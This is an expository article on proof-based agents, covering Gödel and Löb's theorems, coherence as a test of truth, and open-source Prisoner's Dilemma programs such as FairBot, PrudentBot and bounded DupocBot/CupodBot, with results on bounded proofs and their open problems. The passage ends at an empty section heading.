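# Proof-based agents and the limits of provability and coherence as tests of truth

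## Proof, truth and coherence: the background

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses what to do by searching for formal proofs about the consequences of its own actions. Such programs have been studied since about 2010 in agent foundations, a field that uses decision theory and mathematical logic to ask how an idealised reasoner should think about a world that contains it. They appeal to researchers partly because their behaviour can be described exactly. Once the source code of a program and of everything it deals with is fixed, "this program takes the left-hand box" is a mathematical statement, as precise as one about prime numbers. The program itself may try to prove that statement, and a program that reasons about its own proofs is subject to theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb established between the 1930s and the 1950s about what a formal system can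 and cannot establish about itself. Later researchers replaced proofs with probabilities, requiring only that an agent's degrees of belief fit together, and found that closely related theorems applied.

### Formal proofs and Peano Arithmetic

A formal system consists of a precisely specified language, some axioms in that language, and rules for getting new sentences from old ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier formulas. Checking a proof requires no insight, so a program can do it.

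Proof-based agents usually work in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a name for zero, a stroke (′) for the successor, or next number, signs for addition and multiplication, and the usual logical symbols. A few axioms govern these symbols: zero is not the successor of any number, no two numbers have the same successor, x + 0 = x, x + y′ = (x + y)′, and two similar rules cover multiplication. PA also has the induction scheme, which says that if 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. The scheme gives one axiom for each property that a formula can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given formula is one of them.

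A very short proof in PA shows that 1 + 1 = 2. The formal names of 1 and 2 are 0′ and 0′′. The addition rule for successors gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, the rule for zero gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, and substituting the second into the first gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′.

### How arithmetic comes to be about proofs and programs

PA's formulas are only about numbers. Gödel found a way for them to describe formulas and proofs too, by giving every symbol of the language a number and then coding each sequence of symbols as a single number. Every formula and every proof then has a code, called its Gödel number, and operations on text become operations on numbers. Negating a formula, for instance, corresponds to an arithmetical function from the formula's code to the code of its negation. Checking a proof corresponds to checking an arithmetical relation. The formula Prf(p, x) holds when p is the code of a correct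 PA proof of the formula with code x, and ⌜φ⌝ is the Gödel number of φ. The provability box □φ abbreviates the sentence "there is a number p such that Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝)".

□φ is easily confused with the claim that PA proves φ, written PA ⊢ φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes them by noting that PA ⊢ φ is a claim about PA made from outside it, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in a PA proof. For any particular number p, PA can prove or disprove that p is the code of a proof of φ. So if φ has a proof, PA can prove □φ. If φ has no proof, however, a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on never ends, and nothing so far guarantees that PA can prove that it never ends.

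A completed run of a program can also be encoded as a number, since it is a finite sequence of states, each of which determines the next. "This program halts on input n with output a" then becomes "there is a number that encodes such a run", and PA proves every true sentence of that form. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) simplifies further by treating agents as formulas of PA with one free variable. To find out what agent X does against agent Y, one substitutes Y's Gödel number for X's variable. X cooperates with Y if the resulting sentence, X(Y), is true of the ordinary numbers, and defects if its negation is true. In the paper, an agent's "source code" means its Gödel number.

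A program can refer to its own source code by storing an incomplete text together with an instruction for completing it. It cannot contain a complete copy of itself, since that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. For example, anyone who obeys the following order will print the order itself: *Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Programmers call this technique quining, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any program can obtain its own code in some such way.

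The counterpart for sentences is the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* constructs D by substitution. Let B(x) be the formula that holds of a number x when substituting the numeral for x into the formula with code x yields a sentence whose code has property A. Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be B(k). Then D is true exactly when substituting k into the formula with code k yields a sentence whose code has property A, and that sentence is D.

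People often describe such a D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompleteness cautions that the lemma gives only a provable equivalence, so D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning. The equivalence is enough to prove the theorems.

### Provable, consistent, true

The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "x has no proof", gives a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because the correctness of any given proof in PA is itself provable in PA. But by the equivalence it would also prove ¬□G, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction, G has no proof in PA. G is true exactly when it has no such proof, so in that case G is true. This is the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

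His second theorem concerns consistency. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and let Con(PA) be the sentence ¬□⊥. PA can carry out the argument of the last paragraph, so it proves that Con(PA) implies G. If it also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which it cannot do. So no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.

The theorem restricts only what a system can prove about itself. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's own. One can also add Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, as an axiom. Barasz and colleagues use a series of theories built this way: PA+1 is PA with Con(PA) added, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each theory proves the consistency of the one below it, but none proves its own. Adjacent theories differ even in what they prove about very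 simple programs, such as an agent that always defects. PA proves that this agent defects, but it does not prove that PA has no proof that the agent cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so ruling out such a proof requires first ruling out inconsistency. PA+1 can rule it out immediately because it has PA's consistency as an axiom.

Much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up four properties a sentence can have. It may be provable in PA. It may be consistent with PA, meaning that adding it to the axioms yields no contradiction. It may be true of the ordinary numbers. It may be true in some nonstandard model, a structure that satisfies all the axioms of PA but contains, besides the ordinary numbers, extra elements that come after all of them. A theory is sound if it proves only sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers, and soundness is stronger than consistency.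 If PA is sound, the four properties are related as follows.

| Sentence | Provable in PA | Consistent with PA | True of the ordinary numbers | True in some nonstandard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Con(PA) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬Con(PA) | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1 + 1 = 3 | no | no | no | no |

The columns for consistency and nonstandard models agree in every row, but neither shows whether a sentence is true. They must agree because, by standard results of logic, a sentence is consistent with PA exactly when it holds in some nonstandard model of PA.

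PA does not prove Con(PA). As Solovay (2004) points out in *PA is consistent*, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is therefore consistent if PA is, yet it proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent. *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* (2024) adds that the theory also proves its own inconsistency, even though it is consistent. This follows because PA can prove that any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in a theory with more axioms.

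In any model of PA + ¬Con(PA), some element p satisfies the formula Prf(p, ⌜⊥⌝). But for each ordinary number n, PA proves that n is not the code of a proof of ⊥, so p must be a nonstandard element, one that is not an ordinary number. Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, grants that a model of arithmetic according to which arithmetic is inconsistent sounds very weird, but removes much of the weirdness by separating the model's standard elements from the rest. Although p satisfies the formula, it does not code any finite sequence of lines that a person or a machine could write down. Artemov, in *Two Models of Consistency*, traces Gödel's second theorem to the same distinction, because the formal "for all x" ranges over every element of a model, possibly including nonstandard ones, and so is stronger than "for every natural number".

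A program can search for a contradiction in PA by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping if it finds the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that this program eventually stops. It also proves, for each particular number of steps, that the program has not stopped yet. If PA is consistent, the program runs for ever. An agent that relied on this theory would then wait for ever for the program to stop, without ever finding a contradiction in the theory.

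### Truth has no formula

PA can define provability, but Tarski's theorem shows that it cannot define truth, so an agent reasoning in PA has no truth formula with which to reason directly about whether its theorems are true. Suppose there were a formula Tr(x) in the language of arithmetic for which PA proved Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬Tr(x), yields a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), a formal version of the Liar sentence "this sentence is false". PA would also prove Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, which together with the first equivalence gives a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it has no such formula. By a similar argument, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers.

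Truth and provability therefore differ, because a formula defines provability but no formula defines truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gödel reached his incompleteness theorems this way, after first seeing that truth had to be undefinable in the system.

A more immediate consequence for an agent concerns PA's soundness. PA cannot formulate the sentence "Everything PA proves is true". The nearest substitute is a list, which logicians call a reflection principle, containing the sentence □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for each φ. Somebody who believes that PA is sound believes every item on the list. When φ is ⊥, the item is □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing Con(PA), so PA does not prove the whole list. This does not settle which of the other items PA proves.

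### Löb's theorem

Löb answered this in 1955, while working on a puzzle that Leon Henkin had set three years earlier about sentences equivalent to their own provability. The answer is as disappointing as it could be. PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. (Löb credited the general form of the theorem to the anonymous referee of his paper, who turned out to be Henkin.)

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

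The proof uses three facts about the box, the derivability conditions, which Löb isolated in the same paper:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. When a proof exists, PA can check it.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). PA proves that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ.
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. PA proves, of any φ, that if it has a proof then PA can check that proof.

Now assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The argument follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with the steps slightly rearranged. It starts from a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

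1. PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2 again.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from line 4, since D3 supplies □□ψ whenever □ψ holds.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption □φ → φ.
7. PA ⊢ ψ, from line 6 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
8. PA ⊢ □ψ, by D1.
9. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 6 and 8.

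The first five lines hold for any φ at all. The assumption enters only at line 6, and from there the conclusion arrives quickly.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. If PA proved Con(PA), it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's, which some readers may find more intuitive. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves that PA does not prove φ, and hence that adding ¬φ to PA causes no contradiction. PA + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Since ¬φ contradicts PA, PA proves φ.

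Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* uses nonstandard models to explain why □φ → φ is hard to prove, even though it looks obvious. □φ requires only that some element satisfy the proof formula, and in a nonstandard model that element may be an infinite pseudo-proof, which does not guarantee φ. PA's theorems must hold in all its models, including those where □φ is true only because of a pseudo-proof and φ is false.

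An agent can escape Löb's theorem, up to a point, by describing its own proofs differently. J. Barkley Rosser's provability predicate counts φ as provable when there is a proof of φ and no proof of ¬φ with a smaller code. If PA is consistent, this predicate applies to exactly the same sentences as the ordinary box, yet PA proves its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. But Rosser's predicate must fail at least one of the derivability conditions, because otherwise Löb's theorem would apply to it. An agent that reasoned with it would lose an elementary ability, such as knowing that it can chain two proofs together. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) states the general result that if a theory with a little arithmetic proves the Löb conditions for some formula, it also proves Löb's principle for that formula, even if the theory has no computable list of axioms. Löb's principle thus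 follows from the three conditions, which a designer would want an agent's notion of proof to meet.

Löb's theorem can be used to produce proofs as well as to show the limits of provability. Suppose a program's code makes it perform action A as soon as it finds a PA proof that it performs A. PA can prove from the code that the program behaves this way, so PA ⊢ □A → A. By Löb's theorem PA ⊢ A, and the program, if it searches long enough, finds the proof and acts. The rule for acting on such a proof is the only part of the code that favours A. FairBot, an agent that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, cooperates with a copy of itself by the same mechanism.

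Logicians can also study the box by itself, using the modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms for the box are D2 and the formalised version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that the theorems of GL are exactly the propositional principles about provability in PA that PA itself can prove. GL is decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any given principle of this kind is provable in PA, although no algorithm can settle every question of arithmetic.

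### Three senses of coherence

Proof connects a sentence to axioms. Coherence connects beliefs to one another, and philosophers have asked it to do three rather different jobs.

The most ambitious use of coherence is to define truth. According to a coherence theory of truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* formulates it, a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. British idealists such as F. H. Bradley held such views. Their successors disagree about which set to specify (for example, what actual people now believe, or what people would believe at the limit of inquiry) and about what cohering is. Arithmetic illustrates the second disagreement. If cohering with a set only means being consistent with it, then both Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) cohere with the axioms of PA, but they cannot both be true. If it means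 following from the set, then neither coheres, and a theorist who specified those axioms as the set would have to call neither true. Many coherence theorists accept such gaps and give up the principle that every proposition is either true or false.

Coherence may instead serve as a test of truth, while truth itself consists in something else, such as correspondence to the facts. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that this position is unstable. If truth were correspondence, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match reality, and then coherence would be no test of truth. Since it is a test, he concluded, truth must be coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that the argument works only if the test is infallible. A good but fallible test can sometimes give the wrong result, and that is no reason to redefine truth. Rescher's 1973 book has "coherence theory of truth" in its title,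 but it offers a criterion of truth, not a definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes. He starts from a collection of possibly conflicting "truth-candidates", finds the largest subsets that are free of contradiction, and selects the most plausible among these. He needs the plausibility step because consistency alone can't always decide between rival claims. For example, a collection that contains the axioms of PA, Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) has one maximal consistent subset with Con(PA) and another with ¬Con(PA).

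The most modest job for coherence is to constrain rational belief. Laurence BonJour's 1985 account makes logical consistency a necessary condition for a coherent system of beliefs, and treats coherence as increasing with the system's degree of probabilistic consistency. BonJour also wanted coherence to justify beliefs, but one can accept the constraint without that further claim. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and 70 per cent sure that it will not has made a mistake, whatever the weather turns out to be. Being 99 per cent sure of rain and 1 per cent sure of none involves no such mistake, even if tomorrow is dry.

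Most work on logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about statements that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out, uses coherence in this last sense. It requires an agent's probabilities for mathematical sentences to respect the logical relations between those sentences. A researcher can require this without adopting a coherence theory of truth, and may well think that sentences of arithmetic are true or false independently of anyone's probabilities.

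### Having a proof and being right

Suppose an agent has found a PA proof of φ. Anyone who regards PA as sound will take φ to be true, and the agent can use φ in further proofs. But it cannot have proved beforehand, in PA, that its proofs would be reliable in general. Many logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever one knows is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating provability as a notion of that sort, since GL becomes inconsistent if one adds the corresponding axiom for the box. An agent that treats "I can prove it" as "I know it" is therefore assuming that whatever it can prove is true, a general principle that its proof system does not supply.

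Provability is harder to use as a test of truth when φ is about the agent. A proof about which action the agent will take, or about what would follow if it took another, may change what the agent does, whereas a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't change the numbers. The agent's designer also decided how it responds to such proofs. Coherence is not obviously a better test, since even the axioms of PA + ¬Con(PA) are consistent. This leaves the question of what an agent may conclude from the fact that it can prove something, or that its beliefs are coherent.

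## Two programs that cooperate if they can prove the other will

Reasoning about its own proofs can help an agent, and the best-known example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 0 each instead of 2.

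The game changes if each person submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that cooperate with each other can form such an equilibrium. The simplest program that achieves this cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard described it in 1988, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Anyone who submits a different program against CliqueBot gets at most 0 instead of 2, because CliqueBot defects.

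CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with very few programs. Two CliqueBots that use different Gödel numberings or programming languages defect against each other. A list of approved opponents would let it cooperate with more programs, but someone would have to write the list in advance. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do, but if the opponent does the same, each waits for the other to finish and neither ever does.

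### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof. Given the code of an opponent X, it cooperates if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. In symbols,

[FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

The definition mentions FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. For now, the proofs FairBot finds can be any length.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates (CooperateBot) and defects against one that always defects (DefectBot). The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule. Löb's theorem determines which one occurs. Let A be the sentence that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first.

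1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

So the proofs exist, both programs find them, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft. The argument holds even if the two programs have different code. They cooperate rather than defect because FairBot's rule is asymmetric, in that finding a proof of cooperation makes it cooperate, while it defects only if it finds no such proof.

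FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only truths. FairBot cooperates with X only when it finds a PA proof that X cooperates with it, and if PA is sound, X then does cooperate. FairBot's designer assumes soundness, and FairBot acts on the proofs it finds without having to prove that PA is sound.

A consistent proof system would not be enough to protect a FairBot from exploitation. Suppose a FairBot uses PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but falsely proves that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. The opponent always defects, because PA does not prove 0 = 1. But the FairBot's theory proves that PA does, and hence that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and loses 1. The same FairBot still achieves mutual cooperation with other FairBots. Barasz and colleagues point out that it does so with one that uses PA+1,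 although the two theories contradict each other about whether PA is consistent. The Löbian argument still works because it requires only that both theories contain PA.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, though one might regard it as decent behaviour. They give a deliberately silly example in which somebody with a cold is deciding whether to stay at home. The cold virus could have mutated into something much nastier but hasn't, so with suitable payoffs it can be described as a CooperateBot. Few people would go out and infect their friends to reward the virus for this. Many other things that never respond to anybody's choices can also be described as CooperateBots, and most people exploit them without hesitation.

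PrudentBot is their remedy. It cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable in the same way as FairBot. The second makes it defect against opponents that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

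### Computing what the programs do

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent are provable, namely statements about how the opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. PrudentBot's list contains only DefectBot, and one can write its rule as

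[PB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D]).

The last part expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 is PA with the axiom ¬□⊥ added. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently if their code differs, even when they behave identically.

One can mechanically calculate what two modal agents do when they meet, even though their rules refer to each other and so look circular. The calculation uses the provability logic GL, and it works because every mention of the opponent's action is inside a box. It takes place on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world with a lower number, and the other logical symbols work as usual. The value of a boxed formula at a world therefore depends only on lower-numbered worlds, so one can fill in the values in order, starting at world 0.

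World 0 has nothing below it, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. It corresponds to the nonstandard models in which PA is inconsistent. At world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. For sentences built only from ⊥, boxes and the logical connectives, which include all claims about how one modal agent acts against another, PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true at every world, and PA+n proves it exactly when it is true at every world from n upwards. The truth value of such a sentence always stops changing at some world, and, given that PA is sound, the final value is its truth value for the ordinary numbers.

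For FairBot against FairBot, the rules are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. At world 0, □A and □B are both true, so A and B are true. At world 1, □A and □B are true because A and B were true at world 0, so A and B are true there too. The same happens at every later world. PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, which matches the earlier result from Löb's theorem.

For PrudentBot against DefectBot, the first box contains "DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot", which is false at every world, so the box reduces to □⊥. The second box contains a conditional whose conclusion, "DefectBot defects against DefectBot", is always true, so this box is true at every world. PrudentBot therefore cooperates exactly where □⊥ is true, which is only at world 0. Its value settles on defection from world 1 onward, so PrudentBot does defect, though proving this requires PA+1 rather than PA.

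The table gives the action of the first-named program in four matches.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

The second row shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it must prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, but that statement is false at world 0. A search for the proof in PA would therefore fail, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

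Barasz and colleagues also prove that a modal agent can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it refers to some third program, as PrudentBot does. Suppose an agent X looks only at how its opponent acts towards X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, and must cooperate with both.

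### Why no modal agent is clearly the best

No program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent, because for any program X someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. The same problem arises when all the programs are modal agents. If two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, since both of them defect against DefectBot.

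A standard of optimality that considers only modal opponents would miss a weakness in JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. A program that cooperates only with opponents that have FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents respond only to behaviour and JustBot behaves just like FairBot.

WaitFairBot<sub>K</sub> is a slow version of FairBot. It defects at every world up to K, whoever its opponent is, and at later worlds cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated with it at every world from K up to that point. Suppose that a modal agent X defects against DefectBot, and that its action against DefectBot has settled by some world below K. At world K, X's action depends only on the worlds below, where WaitFairBot<sub>K</sub> is indistinguishable from DefectBot. So X defects at world K, and WaitFairBot<sub>K</sub>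 never cooperates with it. Any modal agent that correctly defects against DefectBot will therefore miss the chance to cooperate with WaitFairBot<sub>K</sub> if K is large enough.

Other games may not even have an equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices are the same and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that this game has no Nash equilibrium between modal agents, even if each player picks an agent at random. Whatever distribution over agents one player uses, the other has a reply that wins more than half the time.

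Barasz and colleagues still thought it possible that some definition of optimality would fit their intuitions, since nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because the perfect exchange of source code is artificial and the proof searches may be impossibly long.

### Proofs of limited length

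The original FairBot is not a usable program. It defects only after checking every possible proof, and there are infinitely many, so it would never defect. Critch (2016) therefore studied a version, FairBot<sub>k</sub>, that checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate. The notation □<sub>k</sub>φ means "φ has a proof of length at most k".

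Two such programs cooperate if k is large enough, even though a proof that the first cooperates seems to require a proof that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, which would not fit into k characters for any k. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem avoids this regress. Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperate". If the proof system proves, for all k above some point, that □<sub>k</sub>φ[k] → φ[k], then for every sufficiently large k there is a proof of φ[k] of length at most k.

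The theorem works because one proof covers all values of k at once. Applying it to a particular k requires writing k down, which takes only about log k characters in binary. The proof of φ[k] therefore grows much more slowly than k, and for large enough k it fits within the length limit.

This argument depends on how long proofs become when the system reasons about its own proofs. Critch made several assumptions about this. The most demanding was that if φ has a proof of length ℓ, the system can verify that fact with a second proof whose length is at most a constant times ℓ. The published argument contained a mistake. Levine reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap while checking a related open problem, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

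In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replace the assumptions with proofs about a specific system, S. This system is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They measure the length of a proof by the number of symbols in it. They prove a weaker bound than the one Critch assumed, namely that the number of symbols needed to prove that a proof of length ℓ exists is at most a polynomial in ℓ, of degree 16. That is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, because the theorem's proof only requires checking proofs whose length is some power of log k, and any polynomial in such a length is eventually much smaller than k.

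### DupocBot against CupodBot

The bounded FairBot is also called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent defects. Even so, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when k is large. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

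In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solve it for S by symmetry. S doesn't specify which action is 0 and which is 1, so exchanging C and D throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. If C and D are exchanged throughout the code of two programs, their searches therefore succeed or fail as before, and the programs take the opposite actions.

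Exchanging C and D turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the match still has the same two players, with their roles swapped. CupodBot must therefore do the opposite of whatever DupocBot does. If DupocBot cooperated and CupodBot defected, CupodBot would be exploiting DupocBot, which is impossible because S is sound. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

Neither program finds a proof within k symbols in this match, so each acts on its default, with DupocBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating. The statements they failed to prove, that CupodBot cooperates and that DupocBot defects, are therefore both true. Unbounded versions of the two programs reach the same outcome. In the chain of worlds, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects at world 0, and both do the opposite from world 1 onwards.

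Duclaux and colleagues also correct a published claim about DIMCID, another program from the 2022 collection. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. When k is large, it defects against everyone, although Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If DIMCID finds its proof, it defects, so the claim "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Löb's theorem therefore again implies that the claim is provable, without any information about the opponent.

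Errors like this are easy to make by hand, which is a good reason to have a machine check the arguments. Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean 4, a programming language with a small trusted program, the kernel, that verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, of which roughly 96,000 are for the degree-16 bound and the proof that S can verify it. Language models wrote most of the code, but this hardly affects the theorems' reliability because the kernel accepts only valid proofs. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions capture what people mean by a program or by the length of a proof, so a sceptical reader still has to check them. The paper lists ten definitions that everything else depends on.

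### Outcomes that nobody can yet determine

Duclaux and colleagues consider twelve programs, which makes 78 possible pairs, counting each program's match with itself. They determine the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

CupodTrollBot is a simple example. It defects if its opponent's code is literally that of CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates, so it cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot would cooperate in return if it could prove this, but the proof is harder than one would expect, because CupodTrollBot is itself a proof-searching program and cooperates because its search fails. DupocBot must therefore prove, in at most k symbols, that a particular false statement has no proof of at most k symbols.

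The system can always prove such a statement eventually, because there are only finitely many proofs to check, but it can't always do so briefly. Consider a program that searches for a proof of length at most k that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. If there were such a proof, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So there is no such proof, and the program defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof of length at most k, which makes it a bounded analogue of Gödel's sentence G.

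The undecided matches, including the one against CupodTrollBot, are hard to settle because of a question about consistency. Let Con<sub>S</sub>(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction of length at most n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof of this statement grows at least as fast as some positive power of n, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result on whether a proof of length about n exists. If DupocBot found the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, a consistency proof of that length would exist, and both programs would cooperate. If DupocBot doesn't find it, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

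PrudentBot has the same problem, with larger consequences. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids it by using PA+1 when it has to prove that a search fails. With bounded proofs there is no stronger system to move to, only a bigger budget. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that uses the same k for both of its searches, and whether it cooperates with itself, or with DupocBot, depends on the open question. Barasz and colleagues had written that all their theorems would hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters", and a larger budget for the second search might still prove them right. But a bounded PrudentBot is much more delicate than a bounded FairBot, which needs only a proof that makes itself true, because PrudentBot also has to prove that another program's search will fail.

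Nobody knows how large k must be, even for two FairBots. The bounded theorem guarantees that some threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine poses the general question as an open problem: given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long, how long is the shortest proof of P that Löb's theorem guarantees? An explicit polynomial bound would let a designer calculate how much searching two programs must do before they can cooperate. The bounds known so far are too large to be practical. With logarithms to base 2 and all constants ignored, (log k)<sup>16</sup> stays below k only once k exceeds about 10<sup>32</sup>, and a program that had to search through all proofs of that length would never finish in practice. The k actually needed may be far smaller. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and finding the smallest k at which they cooperate.

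### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

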